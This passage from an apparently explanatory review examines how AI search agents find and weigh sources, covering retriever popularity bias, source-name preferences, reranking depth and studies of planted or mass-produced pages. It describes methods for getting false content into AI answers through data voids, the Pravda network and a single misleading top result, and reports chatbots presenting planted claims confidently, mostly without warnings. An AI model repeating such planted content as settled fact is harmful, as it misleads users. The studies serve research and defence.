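There is much less evidence on whether these memories shape queries. Xiao and Yu come closest to testing this. In part of their study, the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure, and asked the agent to check. GPT-5.6 Luna then put the suggested name in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. It found documents supporting the right answer in 20.5% of trials, down from 76%, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

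A name that an agent starts with can therefore narrow what it finds. But these names came from the user, and they were fictional. When the agents had to state their own guess before searching, accuracy changed by less than ten points in either direction, and only one model's change was statistically detectable. That test is also a poor measure of popularity's effect, because the models had no real memories of fictional people. A direct test would compare the names in agents' first queries with all the names that would have fitted. Popularity probably has the largest effect on those first queries, since later ones mostly reuse words from pages the agent has already retrieved.

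### Where the likeness to human memory fails

This resembles availability bias. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) quotes Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, which starts from the old observation that repetition strengthens associations in memory. People then treat a strong association as a sign that something is common. Calderon and colleagues draw a second parallel, to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. In both cases the memory is there, and some extra effort can retrieve it.

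The comparison doesn't hold for the cause of the error. The people who misjudged where the letter K appears had seen a fair sample of English but drew the wrong conclusion from it. OLMo's judgements roughly matched the number of mentions in its training text, so if that text has ten thousand pages on glyphosate and three on the insect, the main fault is in the sample.

People can also correct for availability. The 2018 review cites several studies in which people stopped relying on ease of recall once they could attribute it to something irrelevant. For example, a homeowner who realises that glyphosate comes to mind only because of last night's advertisement can discount how easily they recalled it. A model has no comparable record of where each association came from.

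The other difference is scale. Homeowners remember different things, such as a magazine article or a cousin who dug the roots out, so their first searches differ. But everyone who uses the same model starts from the same memory, so a treatment the model fails to recall can be missing from many searches at once.

### The retriever

Agents often send queries to a dense retriever, a search engine that turns text into lists of numbers and compares those instead of the words. It learns from examples which numbers to give each name. A rare name appears in few examples, so its numbers may be too close to those of a similar name, and the retriever may confuse Pope John XIX with Pope John X. Keyword search doesn't have this problem, because it looks for the name itself.

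*RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on PopQA, a question set from Mallen's group. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the answer appeared in the first ten passages. BM25 is a standard keyword-search formula, and NV-Embed is a large dense retriever from 2024.

| Subject of the question | BM25 | NV-Embed | Retrained dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
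| Rare | 62.6 | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| In between | 46.2 | 63.5 | 76.8 |
| Frequent | 53.8 | 89.9 | 81.3 |

Keyword search did better on rare subjects and much worse on the others. The retrained model in the last column started as an older dense retriever that found only 52.3% of the answers on rare subjects. The researchers trained it on about 22,000 more questions about obscure subjects, keeping only those whose wording another model could reconstruct from the numbers. It then beat BM25 on rare subjects by 12 percentage points, so dense retrieval's weakness on these subjects comes from the training, not the method itself. The retrained model still had trouble with unusual spellings. Sending each question to whichever method suited it improved the results further.

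On a second set of questions, NV-Embed and BM25 both scored about 48% for rare subjects. The ready-made dense retrievers in the comparison all date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Dense retrievers also miss things for reasons other than rarity. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) took pairs that a database links, such as a church and Romanesque architecture, and checked whether a query about one returned the other's Wikipedia paragraph among the first 50 of 800 candidates. Contriever, an older retriever, succeeded about 11% of the time on average, compared with 6% for picking at random. Newer retrievers did better, but all eight consistently missed some subjects. Taghavi and colleagues could predict fairly well which ones from the embeddings alone, and adding background from Wikipedia to the documents improved the rankings. They did not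 measure popularity, so some of the missed subjects may be famous.

Popular answers can have an advantage too. Modern retrievers start out as language models and keep some of what those models learned. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight retrievers pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer. One sentence had the answer that the underlying model expected, and the other had an alternative. The more strongly the model expected an answer, the higher the retriever tended to score the sentence containing it. The correlation ranged from 0.21 to 0.52 and was highest for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, one of the newest retrievers.

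The preference remained even when every answer in the comparison was correct, which is the case that matters most for the long tail. If several treatments work against knotweed, a retriever could rank pages on glyphosate above equally relevant pages on the insect. An agent would then read about glyphosate first, even if it had avoided naming glyphosate in its query.

These were single sentences written to a template, and the researchers included only cases where the model already favoured the expected answer. Long web pages give a retriever much more information to use. Commercial search engines also combine many signals, and the companies that run them publish little about those signals, so the size of the effect in ordinary web search is unknown.

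### Order

The order of the results then affects which answer the agent accepts. In Xiao and Yu's November 2026 experiments on anchoring, agents adopted a wrong answer more often when a misleading document stood above the correct one. They detected this increase in nine of ten models, ranging from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5. The increase was 15 points for Claude Sonnet 5, 26 for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

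GLM-5 declined to choose an answer in 89% of trials, and the researchers counted those trials as not adopting the wrong answer. Its low figure therefore doesn't show that it weighed the evidence well.

The effect mostly disappeared when the agents got all the evidence in full. Only Qwen3-Next still showed one, of 7.5 points. This suggests that agents should read more before they decide, but some of the improvement may have come from a change in the balance of evidence. The first page of results had one document on each side, while the full evidence had three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one.

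The fictional documents had no popularity. On the real web, popularity helps determine which page ranks first, so an agent that favours the first result brings the search engine's bias into its answer.

Being listed early can put an item at a disadvantage. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three small open models reorder lists of films and books, with the same items in 20 different starting orders. In the case they examined most closely, items near the start of the list were less likely to end up in the top five than items further down. Averaging the rankings from three shuffled lists made the results more consistent but took three times as much computation. Shuffling stops any item from benefiting from its place in the list, whichever places a model favours.

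Developers have also seen agents outside the laboratory choose bad sources because they ranked highly. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that human testers noticed early versions of its research agents consistently choosing content farms, which mass-produce articles to rank well in search engines, over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions "helped resolve this issue".

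Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't establish that rank was the cause. Content farms also tend to match a query's wording closely, and PDFs can be awkward for software to read. But the case suggests that an agent may need explicit instructions to look past a page's rank.

### Source names

An agent can also judge a page by the name of the site. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026), Song, Park and colleagues gave 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers to agents built on 12 models. Each search returned up to ten web results. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position.

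All 12 models preferred some sources to others, and they largely agreed on which. This preference often outweighed a real difference in quality. When an item from a preferred source met one fewer requirement than an item from a disfavoured source, and the agent chose only one of the two, it typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time when the worse item came from the disfavoured source and the better one from the preferred source, and 19% of the time when both sources were neutral.

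To isolate the effect of the name, Song and colleagues swapped the source names and web addresses within pairs of equally suitable items, leaving the titles and descriptions unchanged. The preferred name raised an item's chance of selection in all 36 combinations of model and subject, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the rise was 27 points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for academic papers.

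The models did not always prefer popular sites. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia, which is also well known. Sites that seldom appeared in the results had too little data for individual scores, so the experiment doesn't show how agents treat truly obscure sites.

Training can create such preferences without anyone intending it. The researchers invented shop names and trained three small models to pick the better of two products. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the examples, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time when the products were equally good. When the name appeared on the better product in half of the examples, they chose it about half the time. Balanced examples also removed an existing preference for Amazon. An obscure site rarely appears in training, so models have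 little chance to learn a preference for it. That may be one reason why the domains agents cite are more popular than the ones they retrieve.

Agents relied on names most when they lacked information. Some requests set a price limit when neither item's description gave a price, and the models sometimes assumed that a preferred shop would be cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both items reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that a web address has nothing to do with price made almost no difference. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one bias with another and requires knowing which shop the model disfavours.

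Opening the page probably does for a research agent what supplying the price did in the experiment, because the agent can then judge a field trial by its methods. Hiding the names also weakened the preference, but it would be risky for factual questions, because the publisher of a medical claim is legitimate evidence about whether to believe it. The site that lists a hotel room matters much less if the room meets every requirement.

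### One page through every stage

An invented example shows how these effects combine. A university's field trial of knotweed treatments is reliable but obscure, and a famous gardening site has published an equally reliable summary of it. A homeowner's agent sends one query and gets ten results. The table gives each page's chance of getting through each stage, assuming it got through the previous one.

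| Stage | Field trial | Famous site |
|---|---|---|
| The query uses terms that fit the page | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| The page appears in the ten results | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The agent opens it | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The agent relies on it and cites it | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| **All four** | **0.18** | **0.49** |

The famous site is at most a third more likely than the field trial to get through any one stage, but it is nearly three times as likely to end up in the answer. Removing the gap at one stage helps only a little. If the agent opened the field trial as readily as the famous site, the trial's overall chance of ending up in the answer would rise from 18% to 24%.

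Searching more widely helps with the first two stages. A single query has a 42% chance of bringing up the field trial (0.70 × 0.60), and three independent queries have an 80% chance of doing so at least once (1 − 0.58³). The trial's overall chance would then be 34%, compared with 67% for the famous site. The famous site's advantage falls from nearly threefold to twofold, and most of the remaining advantage comes from which pages the agent opens and cites.

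But real queries are rarely independent. If the trial tested the insect and all three queries name glyphosate, the second and third will add very little.

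## What deeper retrieval finds and what it lets in

An agent that searches far more than a person would can find sources that specialists have missed. In October 2025, the mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney announced the results of thousands of GPT-5 queries about problems posed by Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a public website. GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open, and significant partial results on eleven others. One of the ten solutions, by Christian Pommerenke, dated from 1961.

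Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, which misleadingly suggested that the model had solved them itself. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a paper with a solution. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had made a similar announcement, clarified that GPT-5 had only found solutions in the literature.

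Mathematicians concluded that GPT-5 had proved nothing new in these cases but was very useful for searching the literature. Terence Tao argued that AI's most productive near-term use in mathematics would be time-consuming routine work like this, rather than the hardest problems.

Deep search is unusually well suited to finding published solutions to math problems, because one forgotten paper can settle a problem. A mathematician can check whether the paper's proof answers the question, so a false lead wastes some time but doesn't end up on the list of solutions. A homeowner with forty pages about knotweed has no similar way to check their claims.

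### More useful pages, but a smaller share

Suppose the homeowner's agent gets a hundred results. Five of the first ten are useful, meaning relevant and accurate, but only nine of the next ninety are. A filter, such as a language model that reads each page, keeps 90% of the useful pages and 10% of the rest.

| | First 10 | Next 90 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful pages | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Other pages | 5 | 81 | 86 |
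| Useful pages kept | 4.5 | 8.1 | 12.6 |
| Other pages kept | 0.5 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Useful share of pages kept | 90% | 50% | 59% |

Reading all hundred results instead of the first ten nearly triples the number of useful pages kept, from 4.5 to 12.6, but lowers the useful share of the pages kept from 90% to 59%. The filter is equally accurate throughout the list. It is nine times as likely to keep a useful page as any other page, so it multiplies the odds that a page is useful by nine. Those odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1 in the first ten results, but only from 1:9 to 1:1 in the next ninety, so half of the extra pages kept are not useful.

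Someone compiling a list of every knotweed trial would want all 12.6 useful pages and could discard the other 8.6 by hand, but an agent that writes its answer from everything it keeps may do better with just the first ten results.

A better filter would make deep reading more attractive, especially if it let in fewer bad pages. Keeping every useful page would raise the useful share of the hundred only from 59% to 62%, while wrongly keeping 1% of the other pages instead of 10% would raise it to 94%. Checking a proof is this second kind of filter. The calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are random, but pages written to deceive it would get through more often.

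### Why the top-scoring page tends to disappoint

Agents often pick the page with the best score instead of keeping every page that passes a test. *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a decision analysis paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, describes the problem with this. Every score combines a page's real quality with some error, so the page with the highest score is usually overrated, even if the scores are right on average.

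Suppose the pages are all equally good, and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring page will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average with ten pages, and by about 2.5 points with a hundred.

An overrated page can still be the best choice. If the quality of the pages also varies with a standard deviation of one point, half of the top-scoring page's lead over the average is real. With ten pages, the top page is about 1.1 points better than average and overrated by another 1.1. With a hundred pages, both figures rise to about 1.8.

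Retrieving more pages makes the reranker's choice worse when most of the added pages are poor and the reranker occasionally makes a large mistake. Suppose only one page answers the question, and the reranker gives it a good score but has a 1% chance of scoring each irrelevant page even higher. The chance that an irrelevant page comes first is 9% among ten results and 63% among a hundred.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each score towards what one would have expected before seeing it, and to move unreliable scores furthest. For search results, the obvious basis for that expectation is the page's original rank, which partly reflects popularity, so the correction would bring back some of the bias that deeper retrieval was supposed to avoid. Rechecking the top few pages by a different method doesn't have this drawback, and a different method is less likely to repeat an error that raised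 a page's score.

### How many results to rerank

Rerankers have the same problem in practice. In *Drowning in Documents*, Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) gave rerankers of the time more and more documents to score. The rankings improved at first and then got worse, sometimes ending up worse than those of the original search. The rerankers also gave high scores to some documents unrelated to the query.

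Models have changed since then, but looking beyond the first few search results still helped in 2026. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a reranker to choose pages that together cover the question, don't repeat each other and come from suitable sources. Choosing from the first 30 Google results, it raised a small research agent's average score on four tests from 54.0 to 60.1. Seven other rerankers raised the average to between 56.1 and 57.5.

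Liu and colleagues then varied the number of results from 10 to 50. The benefit levelled off or reversed after 30 on a test of website navigation and after 40 on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. However, they had trained the reranker only on lists of 10 to 40 results, not 50. The reranker also processed the whole list at once, and they suspect that the long input itself reduced its accuracy.

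Splitting the list into groups avoids very long inputs but adds work. In *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026), a reranker went through 50 documents in overlapping groups of 20 and so processed each document 1.6 times on average.

In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, Tatar and Şener (2026) had two commercial models score each document separately, so a longer list didn't mean a longer input. The task was to find evidence for or against 300 scientific claims in a collection of 5,183 documents. Reranking the first 50 results raised the quality of the top ten, measured from 0 to 1, from 0.64 to 0.75 with one model and 0.78 with the other. Extending the list to 100 brought in more relevant documents and roughly doubled the cost of scoring, but made no statistically clear difference to the final ranking.

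The best depth also depends on the first search. In *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) reranked up to 1,000 results for each of 1,000 queries that people had typed into Bing. For each query, they found the smallest depth that gave the best possible top ten.

The best depth averaged about 20 when the first search used SPLADE, a keyword method that learns which words matter, and roughly 200 when it used the keyword formula BM25. SPLADE had already put most of the good pages near the top, so there was little to gain from going deeper, while BM25 had left more of them further down.

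Individual queries varied widely around these averages. Reranking more results generally helped with a query about who sings a particular song, but not with one about where a county fair takes place. For some queries, reranking too many results made the top ten worse than not reranking at all.

Choosing the best depth for each BM25 query would have improved the rankings by more than 7% over always reranking 1,000 results. But Huo and colleagues picked these depths after seeing the scores, and a language model had judged which pages were relevant. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to the 7% too, because some depths looked best only by luck.

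A more practical method had a language model rate the first ten results before reranking, then used that rating to choose the depth. This cut the average depth from 1,000 to about 330 with no loss of quality. Most of the eleven standard methods for predicting query difficulty were much less useful.

These results suggest that a fixed limit of 30 or 40 will be too high for some long-tail queries and too low for others. The right page will already be near the top if the search engine handles a rare name well, but otherwise the agent may have to go much further down. Going further helps only if the agent can recognise the right page.

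### Longer lists for agents

An agent can search again with different words, so a page that ranks low in one search may rank higher in the next. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests how retrieval affects agents, using 830 questions from an OpenAI test of hard-to-find facts and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents built around them. People checked which documents supplied the evidence for each answer, an average of 6.1 documents per question.

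To answer one question, an agent must identify a state from clues about its tall capitol, its population growth and the year its governor married, then name the state bird. The answer is Idaho's mountain bluebird. A single query is unlikely to find all the evidence for such a question. When Chen and colleagues used each whole question as a query, BM25's first five results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents, and its first thousand contained 13.7%. A large dense retriever found 14.5% in its first five results and 76.7% in its first thousand.

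Agents did far better by writing their own queries, but their accuracy still depended on the retriever. Replacing BM25 with the dense retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 percentage points. GPT-4.1's main problem was finding the evidence. It answered 14.6% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25, and 93.5% when the researchers gave it the evidence documents.

Dense retrievers did worse in a larger collection. When Chen and colleagues expanded the collection to 9.8 million documents, the share of evidence in the best retriever's first hundred results fell from 47.7% to 37.6%. Nobody had checked the new documents, so some might have been useful substitutes. But the two small models tested with this retriever also answered fewer questions correctly, so any substitutes didn't make up for the loss. BM25 improved in the larger collection, probably because it had better statistics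 on which words are rare.

Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, tested whether keyword search would be good enough if agents could look further down the results. Their software retrieves up to 1,000 documents per query but shows the agent only five excerpts at first. The agent can then page through the list, open a document or write a new query.

With five results per query, GPT-5.4's searches found 70.5% of the evidence documents. The share rose to 86.2% with 100 results and 95.8% with 1,000. But the agent never looked at more than 74.7% of the evidence documents, even counting excerpts. For each question, it made about 18 searches and paged further down a results list less than once on average.

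The 95.8% is also less impressive than it sounds. Eighteen searches of 1,000 results each could cover up to 18% of this collection, while no agent can retrieve a comparable share of the web.

GPT-5 answered 74.6% of the questions correctly with this software, compared with 58.3% in the earlier keyword setup and 73.0% with the dense retriever. Not all of this improvement came from depth, because Hsu and colleagues also adjusted BM25 for long documents. In a separate test on 100 questions, that adjustment alone raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82%. Their test of depth measured how much evidence was found and seen, so it doesn't show how many more questions would have been answered correctly with longer lists.

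What an agent does after a failed guess may matter as much as how many results it retrieves, since more results about the wrong person don't help. GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% with this software and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8%. On the questions where GPT-5.5 did better, it tended to return to the original clues after a failed guess, whereas Claude often kept searching around the same guess.

### More searching or better evidence?

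*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, August 2026) compared six open-weight models on the same 830 questions. All six used the same dense retriever and received five results per search, so differences in how much evidence they found came from their queries.

| Model | Correct answers | Average share of answer documents found | Searches per question (median) |
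|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 |

Of the six models, the most accurate searched the least and the least accurate searched the most. Accuracy correlated strongly with the share of evidence a model found in its first 25 searches (0.99), but hardly at all with the amount of text it took in (0.16).

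Six models are too few to prove much, and a stronger model might be better at both finding evidence and answering. Liu and Zhu therefore also compared models on the same question, using 366 questions for which some models found a document containing the answer and others didn't. Models that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't, so the models were not answering these questions from memory.

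Between 77% and 94% of searches added no new evidence. About half of the evidence the models found in 25 searches had appeared in the first five. Models searched about two to three times as long on questions they got wrong as on questions they got right. The longer searches probably didn't cause most of these errors, because failing to find the answer can lead a model to keep searching.

These findings seem to contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who reported that agents that searched more gave better answers, but they were comparing very different levels of effort. When they raised the reasoning setting of the small model gpt-oss-20B from low to high, its searches per question rose from about 2 to 24, and its accuracy with the dense retriever rose from 13% to 35%. Two searches are rarely enough for questions like these. All six models in the later comparison typically made at least 14,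 and beyond that point the quality of the queries mattered more than their number. The higher setting also let gpt-oss-20B reason for longer, so the extra searches may not explain all of its improvement.

Five of the six models made most of their mistakes when they had found no document containing the answer. Kimi K2.6 made slightly more than half of its mistakes after finding at least one. A longer list of results might help when a model hasn't found such a document, but is unlikely to help when it has.

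No single search style worked best. On the question about the state bird, Kimi K2.6 checked one state after another until Idaho fit the clues. GLM 5.1 settled early on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the remaining clues to match, and named a Himalayan pheasant after 38 searches, one more than Kimi made. On another question, GLM's approach of picking one person and checking the details worked, while Kimi used up 90 searches without finding the author.

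Liu and Zhu repeated the comparison on the live web with four of the models and 200 questions. Accuracy again followed the evidence the models found and had little to do with how many searches and page visits they made. This result is less reliable than the one from the fixed collection because a language model judged the evidence.

### Papers outside the retriever's reach

BrowseComp-Plus questions have definite answers, and a document either supplies evidence for the answer or doesn't. Researchers often need something less definite, such as an old idea that would help with a new problem. For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 computer scientists which earlier papers had helped their projects, or could have. This produced 894 research questions, each worded as it might have been at the start of a project. For each question, the systems searched only papers published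 before the project, from a collection of about 191,000.

Google's Gemini Embedding 2, a dense retriever, placed 70% of the key papers in its first hundred results. Two agents that searched repeatedly with this retriever found at most a handful of the remaining 30%. Of the key papers in the retriever's first hundred results, one agent kept only 57% in its final list of twenty, and the other kept 48%.

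In one case, the deep research agent's first search returned two of the four key papers, in first and fifth place. The agent continued for another 21 steps and left both out of its final list. But follow-up searches sometimes helped. In another case, an agent found a key paper that the retriever had ranked outside the top 100 for the original question, and ranked it second in its final list.

Overall, the best agent built on an older model placed about 42% of the key papers in its top twenty, while the best retriever working alone placed 48%. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and o3 for these agents because they wanted models whose training ended before the projects were published. An agent built on the much newer Claude Fable 5.1 reached 51%, but its training data may have included the finished papers.

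Similarity to the question was a poor guide to which papers mattered. The papers the scientists rejected were at least as similar to it, in wording and meaning, as the ones they credited. Rewriting the questions didn't consistently help, and letting an agent read beyond the abstracts changed the results by at most four percentage points. Reading further down a list sorted by similarity would therefore bring in many more papers on the right topic, but the agent would still have to work out which ones contained a useful idea.

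Long-tail retrieval is probably harder in practice than in this test. Apart from the references in the scientists' own papers, the collection included only papers with at least one citation, so it left out much of the extreme long tail. The scientists also worked mainly from lists that a language model had drawn from their references and from search results, so a useful paper missing from both could easily have gone uncounted.

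### Agents and people with the same search tool

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) gives the most direct comparison between agents and people. Both used the same keyword search to answer 500 questions about 800 PDF documents, including financial filings, legal papers and government reports. The people and the best agent, built on Gemini 3 Pro, both answered 82.2% correctly.

The people answered about half of the questions correctly after a single query, compared with 12% for the agent. The agent caught up by searching more, with a limit of about ten steps. When a query failed, people quickly changed their approach, while agents often made only small changes to the wording. Agents that changed their queries more tended to be more accurate.

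People answered 99.4% of the questions correctly when they were given the right pages. Having to search for the pages lowered their accuracy, partly because it took attention away from reading. Agents may gain more than people from deep searches because they don't get tired, but they also seem to waste more of the effort.

There is much less comparative evidence on research literature. For one paper in ScholarCatalyst, coauthors identified 43–60% of the earlier work that the first author had credited, and 84–88% of their choices matched the first author's. The best retriever placed only 24% of the key papers in its top five. But the coauthors had worked on the project and knew how it turned out, so this is hardly a fair test of literature search.

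In the PDF test, the people and the Gemini agent succeeded on rather different questions. The people correctly answered 54 questions that the agent got wrong, and the agent correctly answered 53 that the people got wrong. Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would have scored about 93%, well above either's own score.

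## How fringe and manufactured pages reach answers

Most of the useless pages an agent finds are only irrelevant, but some are false, and some exist mainly to attract search engines or AI systems. Unreliable pages reach answers in three main ways. Sometimes no better page exists. Sometimes good pages exist, but a false one ranks above them. And sometimes a publisher generates so many pages that one of them matches almost any question. Reading more pages can help when good ones rank lower, but it does little when none exist and may not help against mass-produced pages.

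### When there is nothing better to find

In 2019, Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described "data voids", search topics on which little or no reliable material exists. They identified five kinds, which *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) summarises. One kind follows breaking news. After the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people blamed left-wing groups online before any official information was available.

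Other voids form around newly coined terms, old terms that reliable writers have stopped using, and loaded questions that reliable writers haven't addressed. For loaded questions, different phrases for the same subject lead to different pages. In 2018, for example, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned separate groups of pages with different ideological slants.

A data void becomes harmful when somebody fills it with false information. A page about a term that nobody else uses can rank first with hardly any links, just as a narrow query can move a little-known field trial up the results.

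Guerra and colleagues tested this on the open web in 2026. They invented 56 harmless claims and terms, such as the claim that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red, and published one page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted pages or their contents appeared in 31% of the 504 responses, nearly always as a cited source.

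How visible the page's website was made the largest difference:

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-established site (20 pages) | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New site, submitted to Google (21 pages) | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New site, not submitted (15 pages) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A data void therefore doesn't remove an established site's advantage, at least on Gemini and Sonar Pro. Writing the pages in a style that supposedly works better with AI systems made no detectable difference. Claims tied to recent events reached answers most often and conspiracy theories least often, perhaps because loaded questions make the models more cautious.

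Neither the tone of the question nor the user's choice of model had a statistically detectable effect on how often the planted material appeared. It appeared in 34% of responses to excited questions, 31% to neutral ones and 28% to sceptical ones. The data rule out large effects, such as a halving of the odds.

The 31% depends on how many of the 56 pages were on each type of site, and the questions all used the planted terms or claims, as if the user had already heard of them. It therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary answers contain planted material. A parent who asks about an invented supplement by name is much more likely to get the seller's page than one who asks which supplements are safe for children. Some of the pages only renamed a familiar idea, such as "dual proof login shielding" for two-factor authentication, so citing them might not mislead readers much. On the other hand,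 each void contained only one planted page, and a coordinated campaign could publish many.

### How an answer hides thin sourcing

Only 26.8% of the responses that cited or used planted material gave any warning or expressed any doubt about it. This share did vary with the tone of the question, from 41% for sceptical questions to 25% for excited ones and 16% for neutral ones, which simply asked for information.

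The mix of sources on an ordinary results page can suggest that something is wrong, even without a warning label. Someone who searches for an invented supplement might see the seller's site, two forum threads, and nothing from a hospital or a newspaper. Guerra and colleagues argue that an AI answer removes this signal, because the model writes in the same confident prose whatever sources it finds.

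Citations only partly show readers what the search found. Answers from ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek typically cite only three to five pages, so a short list of sources looks normal. The agent may have chosen the best three of forty good pages, or it may have found only three pages, all written by one company. Readers can't tell from checking the links which kinds of source were missing from the search.

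### The dispute over the Pravda sites

The best-known dispute about data voids concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, argue in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network is flooding the web to influence AI models rather than human readers. They cite a talk in Moscow by the American propagandist John Mark Dougan, who told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

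The American Sunlight Project estimates that the Russian disinformation network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, according to heise online's *Poisoning training data*. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.5% of cases, identified them as disinformation in 48.2%, and gave inconclusive answers in the rest.

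Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Four responses, or 1%, used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

They attribute the Pravda citations to data voids. Three of the questions were about well-covered subjects, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 responses to them cited Pravda. All 34 citations were in responses to the ten narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. If flooding had worked on AI systems in general, some responses about the well-covered subjects should have cited Pravda too.

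Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and failing to separate claims that chatbots repeated from those they debunked. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's breakdown, which counts debunked claims separately. Obscure questions also can't explain the whole gap between the two rates. Alyukov and colleagues adapted five of their own questions from NewsGuard's report and collected 160 responses to them. Even if all 21 responses supporting false claims had come from those five questions, the rate for those questions would have been only 13%. Other differences between the studies include the wording of the questions and NewsGuard's wider range of chatbots.

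The averages also hide large differences between chatbots. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 responses that cited Pravda, Grok gave six, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. But Gemini gave 14 of the 21 responses that supported a false claim. Data voids therefore explain the Pravda citations better than they explain the false answers.

Flooding and data voids are compatible explanations. A network that publishes millions of articles will cover some stories that nobody else does, whether or not it aims to. Riddle similarly argues that the later findings don't contradict NewsGuard's. Lawfare describes how a story can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick it up. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids but doubt that Pravda does, because it mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media cover the same story.

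The evidence supports NewsGuard's account of the network's scale and Alyukov and colleagues' account of where its pages reach answers. Dougan's talk suggests an intention to influence AI. Neither audit shows how often ordinary users get answers that draw on these pages, because both used questions built around known false claims. The audits also can't establish whether the articles have affected models through training, as opposed to live searches.

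The results of NewsGuard's audit may already be out of date. In an informal test that UTS (2025) published in November, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims used in the audit and linked to fact-checkers.

### One false page above many good ones

A false page can mislead an agent even when good pages are easy to find. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small artificial webs with a total of 15,476 articles about invented laws, companies and events. Agents could search and read freely for up to 100 rounds. In half the runs, the researchers placed one false article, written to mislead on that question, at the top of the first list of results.

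| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

GPT-5 lost almost three quarters of its correct answers. It hardly searched more, averaging 6.61 searches and page visits per question instead of 6.45. The models remained confident in their wrong answers, although they had instructions to be sceptical and compare sources.

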